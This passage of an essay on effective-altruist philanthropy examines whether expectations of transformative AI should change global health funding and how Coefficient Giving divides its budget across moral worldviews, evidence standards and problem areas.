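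Jackson Wagner had a different objection. Wagner argued that it would "almost" seem like a parody if a funder became convinced that AI was about to transform the world and then spent everything on quick improvements in welfare instead of trying to influence the transformation. Wagner later explained that this criticism was aimed at very large donors, and that anyone who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable.

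This is a good objection to a funder that spends only on fast programmes. It is weaker against Coefficient Giving, which was rapidly expanding its AI work at the same time. It is also weak against a donor like ScienceMon, who could give to AI safety but would struggle to tell which organisations were good.

Wagner suggested looking for projects between proven health programmes and AI safety research, such as reforming clinical trials so that treatments discovered with AI reach patients sooner, or getting those treatments quickly to people in poor countries who couldn't afford them. Neither is a fast programme, because a country may need years to build the hospitals, laboratories and regulators that trials require. Such work would therefore do badly in the table above.

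But the table assumes that the remaining benefits become worthless once transformative AI arrives. If AI produces many new medicines, the ability to test and approve them becomes more valuable. Short timelines therefore give donors reason to avoid slow programmes whose benefits AI would replace or destroy, but also to start early on those that would help people benefit from AI. Donors can't tell which kind a project is just from how long its benefits take to arrive.

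### How much health funders have planned for AI

For years most people in global health seem to have left AI forecasts out of their decisions. In August 2022, freedomandutility asked effective altruists whether work outside AI ignored timelines (*Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*). Sjlver, who worked for the Against Malaria Foundation, answered that timelines did not affect their daily work of making bednet distributions more efficient and transparent. Another person defended ignoring the forecasts, arguing that health organisations are a hedge in case AI does not transform the world, so they should plan for an ordinary future.

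That is a reasonable defence for a charity that distributes nets, since saving children now is worthwhile on almost any timeline. It is much weaker for a funder choosing between nets and a programme whose benefits will come in the 2040s. GiveWell's 1.4% allowance for upheavals implied about a 50% chance of a major disruption within 50 years. Raising GiveWell's total discount rate from 4% to 7% would have cut the estimated value of deworming charities by about 45%, because much of their benefit comes from higher earnings when the treated children grow up.

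Coefficient Giving has since conceded much of the criticism. In June 2026, it invited proposals for work on what transformative AI means for health and wellbeing (Mousa, 2026, *Coefficient Giving RFP*). It acknowledged that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI, and that global health philanthropy has generally assumed the future will resemble the past. It expected to spend $10–30 million on the proposals.

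Coefficient Giving suggested research on how to change cost-effectiveness estimates. Funders might give health much more weight relative to income, as the malaria example suggests, or spend less on problems that AI will soon help to solve. It also suggested projects for a world in which AI makes poor countries poorer. Companies might automate call centres and software outsourcing or move factories back to rich countries, which would remove jobs that have helped countries develop and reduce the tax revenue that pays for clinics. Coefficient Giving was therefore interested in research on taxation and in helping governments redesign cash benefits for workers who lose their jobs.

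This possibility complicates the second reason for the July decision. If AI makes the world richer but leaves some countries behind, the need for aid could grow, and money held back for the 2030s could be very valuable. Rich countries could afford far more aid but might not choose to give it.

The request covers large, sudden changes but excludes catastrophes, which Coefficient Giving's AI fund handles. This division of work is sensible, but a programme's value can depend on both. Analysts will overestimate the expected benefit of saving a child today if they ignore the chance of catastrophe, and may underestimate it by even more if they ignore the chance of a very good outcome.

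Research of this kind may also come too late for the largest decisions. The new grants can last up to two years, so some results may not appear until 2028. Coefficient Giving had been looking since at least March 2026 for ways to act more urgently across all its portfolios in case timelines were short, but even $30 million is only 3% of that year's commitment to GiveWell.

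## Whether budgets divided by moral stance still fit AI risk

Coefficient Giving could commit $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations while its leaders worried more about AI, partly because health grants and AI grants have separate shares of the money and don't compete for every dollar. Karnofsky intended these buckets to protect people's values. Without them, someone who believes that a slightly safer future is worth trillions of lives could always claim a stronger case for the money than someone who wants to prevent malaria. If the two share no common scale, nobody can check whether that claim is fair.

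In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra described two ways of dividing a budget that both seem reasonable. A funder can give each worldview a share that reflects how plausible it is. Or the funder can find a way to compare what different worldviews care about, estimate how much is at stake according to each, and give everything to the one with the most at stake. Cotra thought most reasonable comparisons would favour longtermism, so a funder who found longtermism only 30% plausible might still give it the whole budget. Dividing the money into buckets, mainly according to plausibility, prevents this.

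But a bucket for the interests of present people isn't limited to health. If AI safety saves more of the people alive today than bednets do, whoever manages that bucket should spend it on AI safety.

### Barnes's dilemma

Barnes asked whether people with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by donating to AI safety or to health and animal charities. If health and animal charities do more good, the case for AI safety based on people alive today fails, and donors who aren't longtermists should give elsewhere. If AI safety does more good, those donors need a reason to fund health at all. Worldview diversification can't be that reason, because both causes now appeal to the same values and the choice comes down to "raw cost-effectiveness". He asked about donations instead of careers because the good a donation does doesn't depend on the donor's skills.

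The reply was that AI safety is the better cause, even for people who care mainly about their own group, since a disaster that killed most of humanity would kill most of any group. That is true, but it shows only that everyone has some reason to prevent the disaster. Whether AI safety helps people alive today more than bednets do depends on estimates of risk that differ by a factor of 100 or more. A donor who trusts the superforecasters' low estimates can conclude that the case for AI safety based on people alive today fails, or only just succeeds, and can consistently fund health instead. The dilemma is hard for donors who think the risk is high and that money can reduce it, but who still want to buy bednets.

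### When both buckets choose AI

Suppose a funder gives two managers $500 million each. The present-focused manager thinks a dollar does three units of good in AI safety and two in health. The future-focused manager also counts later generations and puts the figures at 30 and two. Both choose AI safety, so dividing the money between two moral stances has not diversified it across causes.

It can reappear once returns diminish. The table uses Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money achieves about twice as much, and assumes that a dollar spent on health always does two units of good.

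| Total AI spending, compared with the start | Value of one more AI dollar to the present-focused manager | Value of one more AI dollar to the future-focused manager |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | 30 |
| 1.8 times | 2 | 20 |
| 6 times | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 48 times | 0.2 | 2 |

The present-focused manager should want AI spending to grow by about 80% before switching to health, and the future-focused manager should want it to grow 48-fold. If the field starts with $100 million and the future-focused manager adds $500 million, spending is already six times what it was, so the present-focused manager does best by giving all of the other $500 million to health. The two managers then fund different causes, even though both thought the first dollar was better spent on AI.

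This gives some donors a way out of Barnes's dilemma. They can believe that AI safety was the better choice for people alive today and still fund health, because longtermists have already paid for the best AI projects. Whether this works for a donor depends on how large AI's advantage is. Wiblin guesses that AI safety is about 33 times as cost-effective as Coefficient Giving's health bar requires. A donor who believed him should want AI spending to grow about 150-fold before switching to health.

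Returns may also fall more slowly than Karnofsky supposed. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. If the whole field had grown that much and the supply of projects had stayed the same, the present-focused manager would already have gone back to funding health. But better AI systems have made more experiments worth funding. If good projects multiply as fast as funding, both managers should keep choosing AI.

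### Lending between buckets

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) criticised fixed budgets even for managers who disagree about everything. Suppose this year the last $1 million in the AI budget buys two units of safety, while the health team has to reject a $1 million grant that would have saved 300 lives. Next year the AI team has to reject a $1 million grant that would have bought six units of safety, while the last $1 million in the health budget saves 200 lives. If the AI team lends the health team $1 million this year and gets it back next year, the funder gets four more units of safety and saves 100 more lives over the two years, without anyone having to decide how many lives a unit of safety is worth.

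One remedy is to let the teams trade, but Sempere disliked that the division of money would then depend on who negotiated better. He preferred to estimate the relative value of different causes directly, and thought a large foundation could develop much better estimates for less than $10 million. An AI funder would need such estimates most for speculative longtermist work, where he acknowledged they were "very rudimentary."

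The flaw is less serious if a bucket holds capital, as Karnofsky planned, instead of a yearly budget. The AI team can then save its least effective $1 million of spending for next year, and the health team can spend some of its own savings early. Both teams get the same gains without a loan.

Short timelines make this harder, because AI money saved for later may arrive after the important decisions. They also make a new kind of trade possible. An AI manager who expects the crucial period to end in 2028 might borrow $100 million from the health bucket and promise to repay twice as much in 2035. A health manager who expects an ordinary 2035 might gladly agree. Both would expect to benefit, though only one forecast can be right. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had suggested that staff look for deals between worldviews that would give each more capital when it was especially valuable to that worldview.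 Karnofsky's example was an agreement to give the longtermist bucket more if the risk of permanent collapse rose above some level, and less if it fell below another.

### Dividing money by moral stance

A funder could keep dividing its budget by moral stance and let AI grants compete for money in every part, or it could divide the budget another way. The table shows roughly where six kinds of grant would go under a split by moral stance, strength of evidence, how unusual the argument is, or problem.

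| Grant | Who has most reason to fund it | Evidence | Argument | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | People focused on the present | Strong | Ordinary | Global health |
| Cage-free campaigns | People who count animals | Fairly strong | Somewhat unusual | Animal welfare |
| Masks for a severe pandemic | Both present- and future-focused people | Moderate | Ordinary | Pandemics |
| Tests of AI systems for dangerous behaviour | Both present- and future-focused people | Quick results, but no count of lives saved | Unusual in 2016, much less so now | AI |
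| A refuge for 1,000 survivors | Future-focused people | Weak | Unusual | Catastrophic risks |
| Research on whether AI systems can suffer | People who count digital minds | Weak | Very unusual | AI |

Dividing a budget into buckets by moral stance protects the share of people whose values would lose in a single comparison. AI safety belongs in both the present-focused and the future-focused bucket, and has to beat the alternatives in each. If it wins in both, AI may get most of the money, but the buckets will still have worked, because people with different values will each have chosen AI with their own share.

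Dividing a budget by moral stance does not protect a funder against a factual mistake that all its managers share. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, but the present-focused and future-focused managers both relied on the same estimate of 10%, the funder will have wasted both budgets.

Moral stances also don't divide neatly into two buckets. Another person who replied to Barnes objected that he wrote as if the only reasonable options were to care about current generations alone or to accept arguments about astronomical value in the distant future. Someone might doubt those arguments, as Thorstad does, and still care a lot about the next few generations. That view fits neither bucket well, though it is probably more common among the public than the view behind either bucket.

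Open Philanthropy had already faced a version of Barnes's dilemma over animals. In 2023, *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* argued that animal welfare dominates other causes by near-termist standards, so the organisation should raise its share to a majority of near-termist grants over several years. Emily Oehlsen, who led the global health and wellbeing grants and is now Coefficient Giving's president, replied that staff hadn't focused on directly comparing animal welfare with work for humans. They set a separate rough bar for each area and tried to make the last dollar do equal good wherever it was spent within that area.

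The post had claimed that animal welfare was about 1,000 times as cost-effective. Oehlsen put the gap at no more than a factor of ten, which she considered within the margin of error. The estimates differed partly because Open Philanthropy had funded many of the best campaigns for hens since 2016, so the remaining opportunities were much weaker. She also said that the organisation was unsure whether it should equalise returns between humans and animals at all.

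Separate funding bars are easy to defend when people disagree about how much a hen matters, but harder when the causes benefit the same people. A girl in Malawi could die of malaria or in an AI catastrophe, and a present-focused funder should care equally about both. If the funder gives a cause its own budget whenever it outcompetes the others, the divisions between budgets end up protecting causes that would otherwise have lost funding, whatever values those divisions were meant to represent.

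### Dividing it by standard of evidence

A better reason to keep bednets separate from AI safety is that people know much more about what bednets achieve than about what AI safety work achieves. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2024) proposed replacing Open Philanthropy's worldviews with three that would make this reason explicit. "Pure suffering reduction" would mostly fund animal welfare. "Reliable global capacity growth" would fund health and development, because healthy people go on to work, learn and help others. "High-impact long-shots" would include AI safety.

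Chappell thought people had been asking the wrong questions. He was much less sure how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value than whether future people matter or whether belonging to another species is by itself a reason to count less, neither of which he found especially uncertain. Donors who trust these estimates will favour long shots, while others will prefer work that has usually turned out well. On this account, a donor chooses health over AI "on grounds of reliability and robustness", and near-termism has little to do with the choice.

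This answer to Barnes holds even for a donor who thinks AI safety has the higher expected value for people alive today. Such a donor could reserve some money for work with checkable results and take more risk with the rest. *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) suggests a similar division for large donors. As a starting point, it proposes about 70% for low-risk giving backed by good evidence and 20–30% for funds that make enough risky grants to survive many failures.

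A reserved share of the budget lets a funder act on distrust of speculative estimates without putting a number on that distrust. With a single budget, a donor who distrusts Wiblin's guess would have to reduce it, and has no good way to choose by how much. If the donor divided it by ten, AI safety would still pass the health bar, but if the donor divided it by 100, it would fail. Karnofsky saw a deeper difficulty in 2018. Some people distrust any large conclusion that rests on speculation, and they can't use a speculative calculation to check whether their distrust is justified.

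Chappell's particular buckets also have problems. One commenter thought that a funder who really wanted to increase human capacity would stop focusing on people in extreme poverty, favour those likely to contribute most, and perhaps try to raise birth rates instead of preventing infant deaths. Chappell replied that saving a life is so much cheaper in poor countries that this outweighs any difference in what people later contribute. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy had always seemed to value saving lives as an end in itself, and that it would be dishonest to adopt a justification that wasn't its real one. Chappell answered that he was trying to change what the organisation honestly believed.

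AI creates a further difficulty that he didn't discuss in the post. A commenter warned that automation could leave human labour with little or no productive value a century from now, which would weaken any long-term benefit from a larger and healthier workforce. On Erdil's median forecast of full automation by 2040, this could happen before a child saved by a bednet this year is old enough for a full-time job. Her life would be just as worth saving, but a bucket that funds health because healthy people are productive depends on AI not transforming the economy soon, even though it is supposed to be the reliable part of the budget.

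Dividing money by strength of evidence would also split the present causes. Pandemic preparedness would fall in the middle, since Chappell considered it far more robust than AI safety but lower in expected value. In AI work, a test of whether a monitoring method catches a misbehaving model can produce results within weeks, while work on preventing an AI-backed dictatorship may never produce any. Because global health also has long shots, one commenter suggested keeping the causes and dividing each into "grounded" and "speculative" work. In global health, malaria nets would be grounded and new self-governing cities speculative. Among catastrophic risks, pandemic prevention would be grounded and defence against hostile AI speculative.

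However, dividing a budget by strength of evidence doesn't protect different moral views. Present-focused and future-focused donors would have to share the speculative portion, and estimates that count trillions of future lives would outweigh the rest there too. A funder that reserved money only for work with strong evidence would keep AI from displacing bednets, but present-focused AI work could still lose funding to refuges and other projects that mainly benefit later generations.

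### Dividing it by how unusual the argument is

Another person who replied to Barnes thought that effective altruists differ mainly in "how far down the crazy train do we go", and much less in whether they count only current people. The phrase comes from Cotra's metaphor of a train to "crazy town". A budget divided on this basis would keep some money for causes that most thoughtful people can accept after a short explanation. This would protect a funder against long arguments in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong.

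The same person showed that even without any concern for future generations, the conclusions can be strange. If advanced technology could make the lives of people now alive more than 1,000 times better, what matters most is that the technology arrives and that they live to enjoy it. Speeding up AI might then be better than reducing its risks, and very cheap cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, might be better still. Chappell similarly noted that near-termism may require putting vast numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people. A present-focused bucket therefore doesn't guarantee moderate spending.

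AI safety has become a much less unusual cause. Berger told Smith that when the organisation first became interested in AI, people asked, "Why would you care about that?" Ten years later, companies and governments employ people to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and a donor can explain a grant for this work in a sentence. Research on AI suffering, or plans based on people living for 1,400 years, would still go in the unusual bucket.

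An argument can become familiar without becoming any better. If AI safety moved into the ordinary bucket because newspapers wrote about it every day, it would compete with bednets for money the funder had set aside for cautious giving, even though nobody had learned more about how many lives its grants save. People also find different things strange. A Washington lobbyist might think it normal to spend millions on AI legislation and bizarre to spend anything on shrimp. Staff would need to agree on whose reaction counts and revise the budget whenever opinion changed.

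### Dividing it by problem

Coefficient Giving's current funds mostly avoid these questions because each covers a single problem. AI has its own fund, so a longtermist and a parent worried about the next five years can both give to it without agreeing about anything else. Giving What We Can defended its own cause area on similar grounds. A fund for one problem also lets specialists build knowledge over many years and protects their budget from sudden changes in philosophical opinion.

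Donors who choose a fund themselves no longer face much of a dilemma. But someone still has to decide how much of Good Ventures' money goes to each fund, and Barnes's question applies fully to that decision. Judging whether $300 million is the right size for an AI fund requires a view about how to compare AI with health, which the funds' names don't provide.

A fund for one problem also doesn't protect the different values of its donors. A single AI budget can hide a choice between present and future people. A parent might give to an AI fund to keep her children safe, and find that its manager prefers projects whose benefits will mostly come after her children have died. A longtermist might find that the fund spends everything on this year's models. Global health has a milder version of this problem, since a single health budget can hide a choice between saving lives and making them happier.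 In the discussion of *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026), one reader wanted donors to support other evaluators and methods as well, including the Happier Lives Institute's approach, which measures improvements in wellbeing.

### Coefficient Giving's four worldviews

The organisation still uses worldviews to advise donors and to divide large sums between causes. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an undated web page that draws on Karnofsky's 2016 essay of the same name, lists four of them:

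- **Global Health and Wellbeing** generally prioritises evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- **Global Catastrophic Risk** covers "low-probability but high-impact events", which might do extraordinary harm or leave humanity permanently short of its potential.
- **Scientific and Technological Progress** emphasises improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
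- **Animal-Inclusive** extends moral concern to animals other than humans.

The four worldviews concern different things, so one person could consistently hold all of them. The animal-inclusive worldview is about who matters, the health worldview is largely about method, the science worldview is a theory of how progress happens, and the catastrophic risk worldview concerns a kind of event. The three worldviews of 2018 were cruder, but they came from only two questions, one about the future and one about animals.

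Longtermism no longer has its own worldview in the budget. The catastrophic risk worldview covers both permanent damage to humanity's potential and extraordinary harm, so it can include longtermists and everyone else. This makes it easier for people to work together, but the budget no longer shows how much money is for future generations. If staff stopped funding refuges and spent everything on protecting people alive today, the catastrophic risk total might stay the same.

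Many of the people who work on AI risk don't think of it as "low-probability". The term fits the organisation's original reasoning, which Berger summarised for Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and the view of someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%. But a person who thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years believes that AI is one of the most serious threats to her children's lives. She doesn't need enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability, and might reasonably wonder whether a fund that calls the danger low-probability takes it as seriously as she does.

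Coefficient Giving's term "low-probability" is defensible if it refers to annual probabilities, since a 10% risk over a decade is only about 1% in any one year. The worldview also has to cover pandemics and other disasters that most people consider unlikely in a given year. But Coefficient Giving could drop the term, because "events that could cause extraordinary harm" describes the same disasters, and donors could accept that description while disagreeing about how likely they are.

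### The argument that worldviews can't be compared

The main defence of the four worldviews is that people who disagree about values may have no neutral way to decide who is right. Coefficient Giving rejects converting everything into a single unit, such as the value of saving a human life today. Someone who values the bonds between people in a living community and someone who adds up welfare across species and millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. The organisation therefore divides money largely according to how credible it finds each worldview. It admits that this philosophical position is controversial and that following it means failing to do the most good by any single standard.

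Moral disagreement is a convincing reason to keep separate money for hens and for future generations, but a much less convincing reason to separate bednets from AI safety work that aims to protect people alive today. Both prevent early deaths, often of the same people, so a healthy year of life works as a common unit. The estimates for AI are terrible, but they can still be compared with those for bednets on the same scale. Part of the catastrophic risk budget therefore needs another justification, and the most plausible one concerns evidence. Coefficient Giving mentions this too, saying it is uncertain about methods as well as values, but most of its argument concerns moral disagreement.

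The argument is also hard to reconcile with Berger's letter for 2025, in which he wrote that Coefficient Giving had historically tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". Under this approach, if an extra dollar would do more good in one fund than in another, money should move to that fund until the returns are roughly equal. But if two worldviews share no scale, nobody can compare the good a dollar does under each. The word "sometimes" may remove the contradiction, since staff could compare bednets with vaccines, or even with AI safety for people alive today, and still decline to compare any of these with an astronomical number of future lives. Neither document explains which comparisons they are willing to make.

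Coefficient Giving also argues, on practical rather than moral grounds, that excellent opportunities under each worldview eventually run out, which is why the present-focused manager went back to funding health. That is a good reason to spend on several causes, but not to reserve a fixed share for any of them. A funder with a single budget would also spread its money if its estimates included diminishing returns.

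### What the categories are still good for

Worldviews can still be useful for dividing budgets even though AI risk matters to several moral stances, because they never consisted only of moral principles. Cotra said in 2021 that the division between longtermists and near-termists was "not a purely philosophical one". People could join the near-termist side because they doubted longtermist population ethics, doubted that anyone could reduce existential risk, or disliked work with poor feedback. Someone who now accepts that AI threatens people alive today hasn't thereby resolved any of these concerns, and may still think that nobody knows how to spend $1 billion well on reducing the risk.

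Values also still matter within the AI budget, since only people who give great weight to future generations have much reason to build refuges or to wait decades for safer AI. This work would lose its funding if funders judged every AI grant by its benefits to people alive today. But if longtermists controlled the whole fund, they might neglect ways to keep people alive and comfortable after an AI takeover.

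Stable categories also help staff. In her 2023 reply, Oehlsen said that even if the organisation decided to move money between animals and humans, it would tell program staff well in advance. A team can't recruit experts or encourage people to start new organisations if it might lose its budget with each new forecast. Working in several fields also lets Coefficient Giving apply what it learns about global health to biosecurity. Donors who feel strongly about one worldview can ignore the others. The organisation recommends spreading money across worldviews mainly for very large sums, and thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to concentrate on one area.

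These are reasons to have an AI fund with specialist staff and a fairly steady budget, but they don't require the funder to treat all of the fund's work as based on one worldview. Staff could check whether each AI programme would meet the health bar through its benefits to people alive today. The present-focused and future-focused parts of the budget could share the cost of programmes that did, and the future-focused part could pay for the rest. The funder would then know how much it was spending for the sake of future generations, which it can't tell from the current categories.

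The test would often be hard to apply, because the same programme could pass under Ord's estimate of the risk but fail under the superforecasters'. Two people with the same values could therefore put the programme in different parts of the budget.
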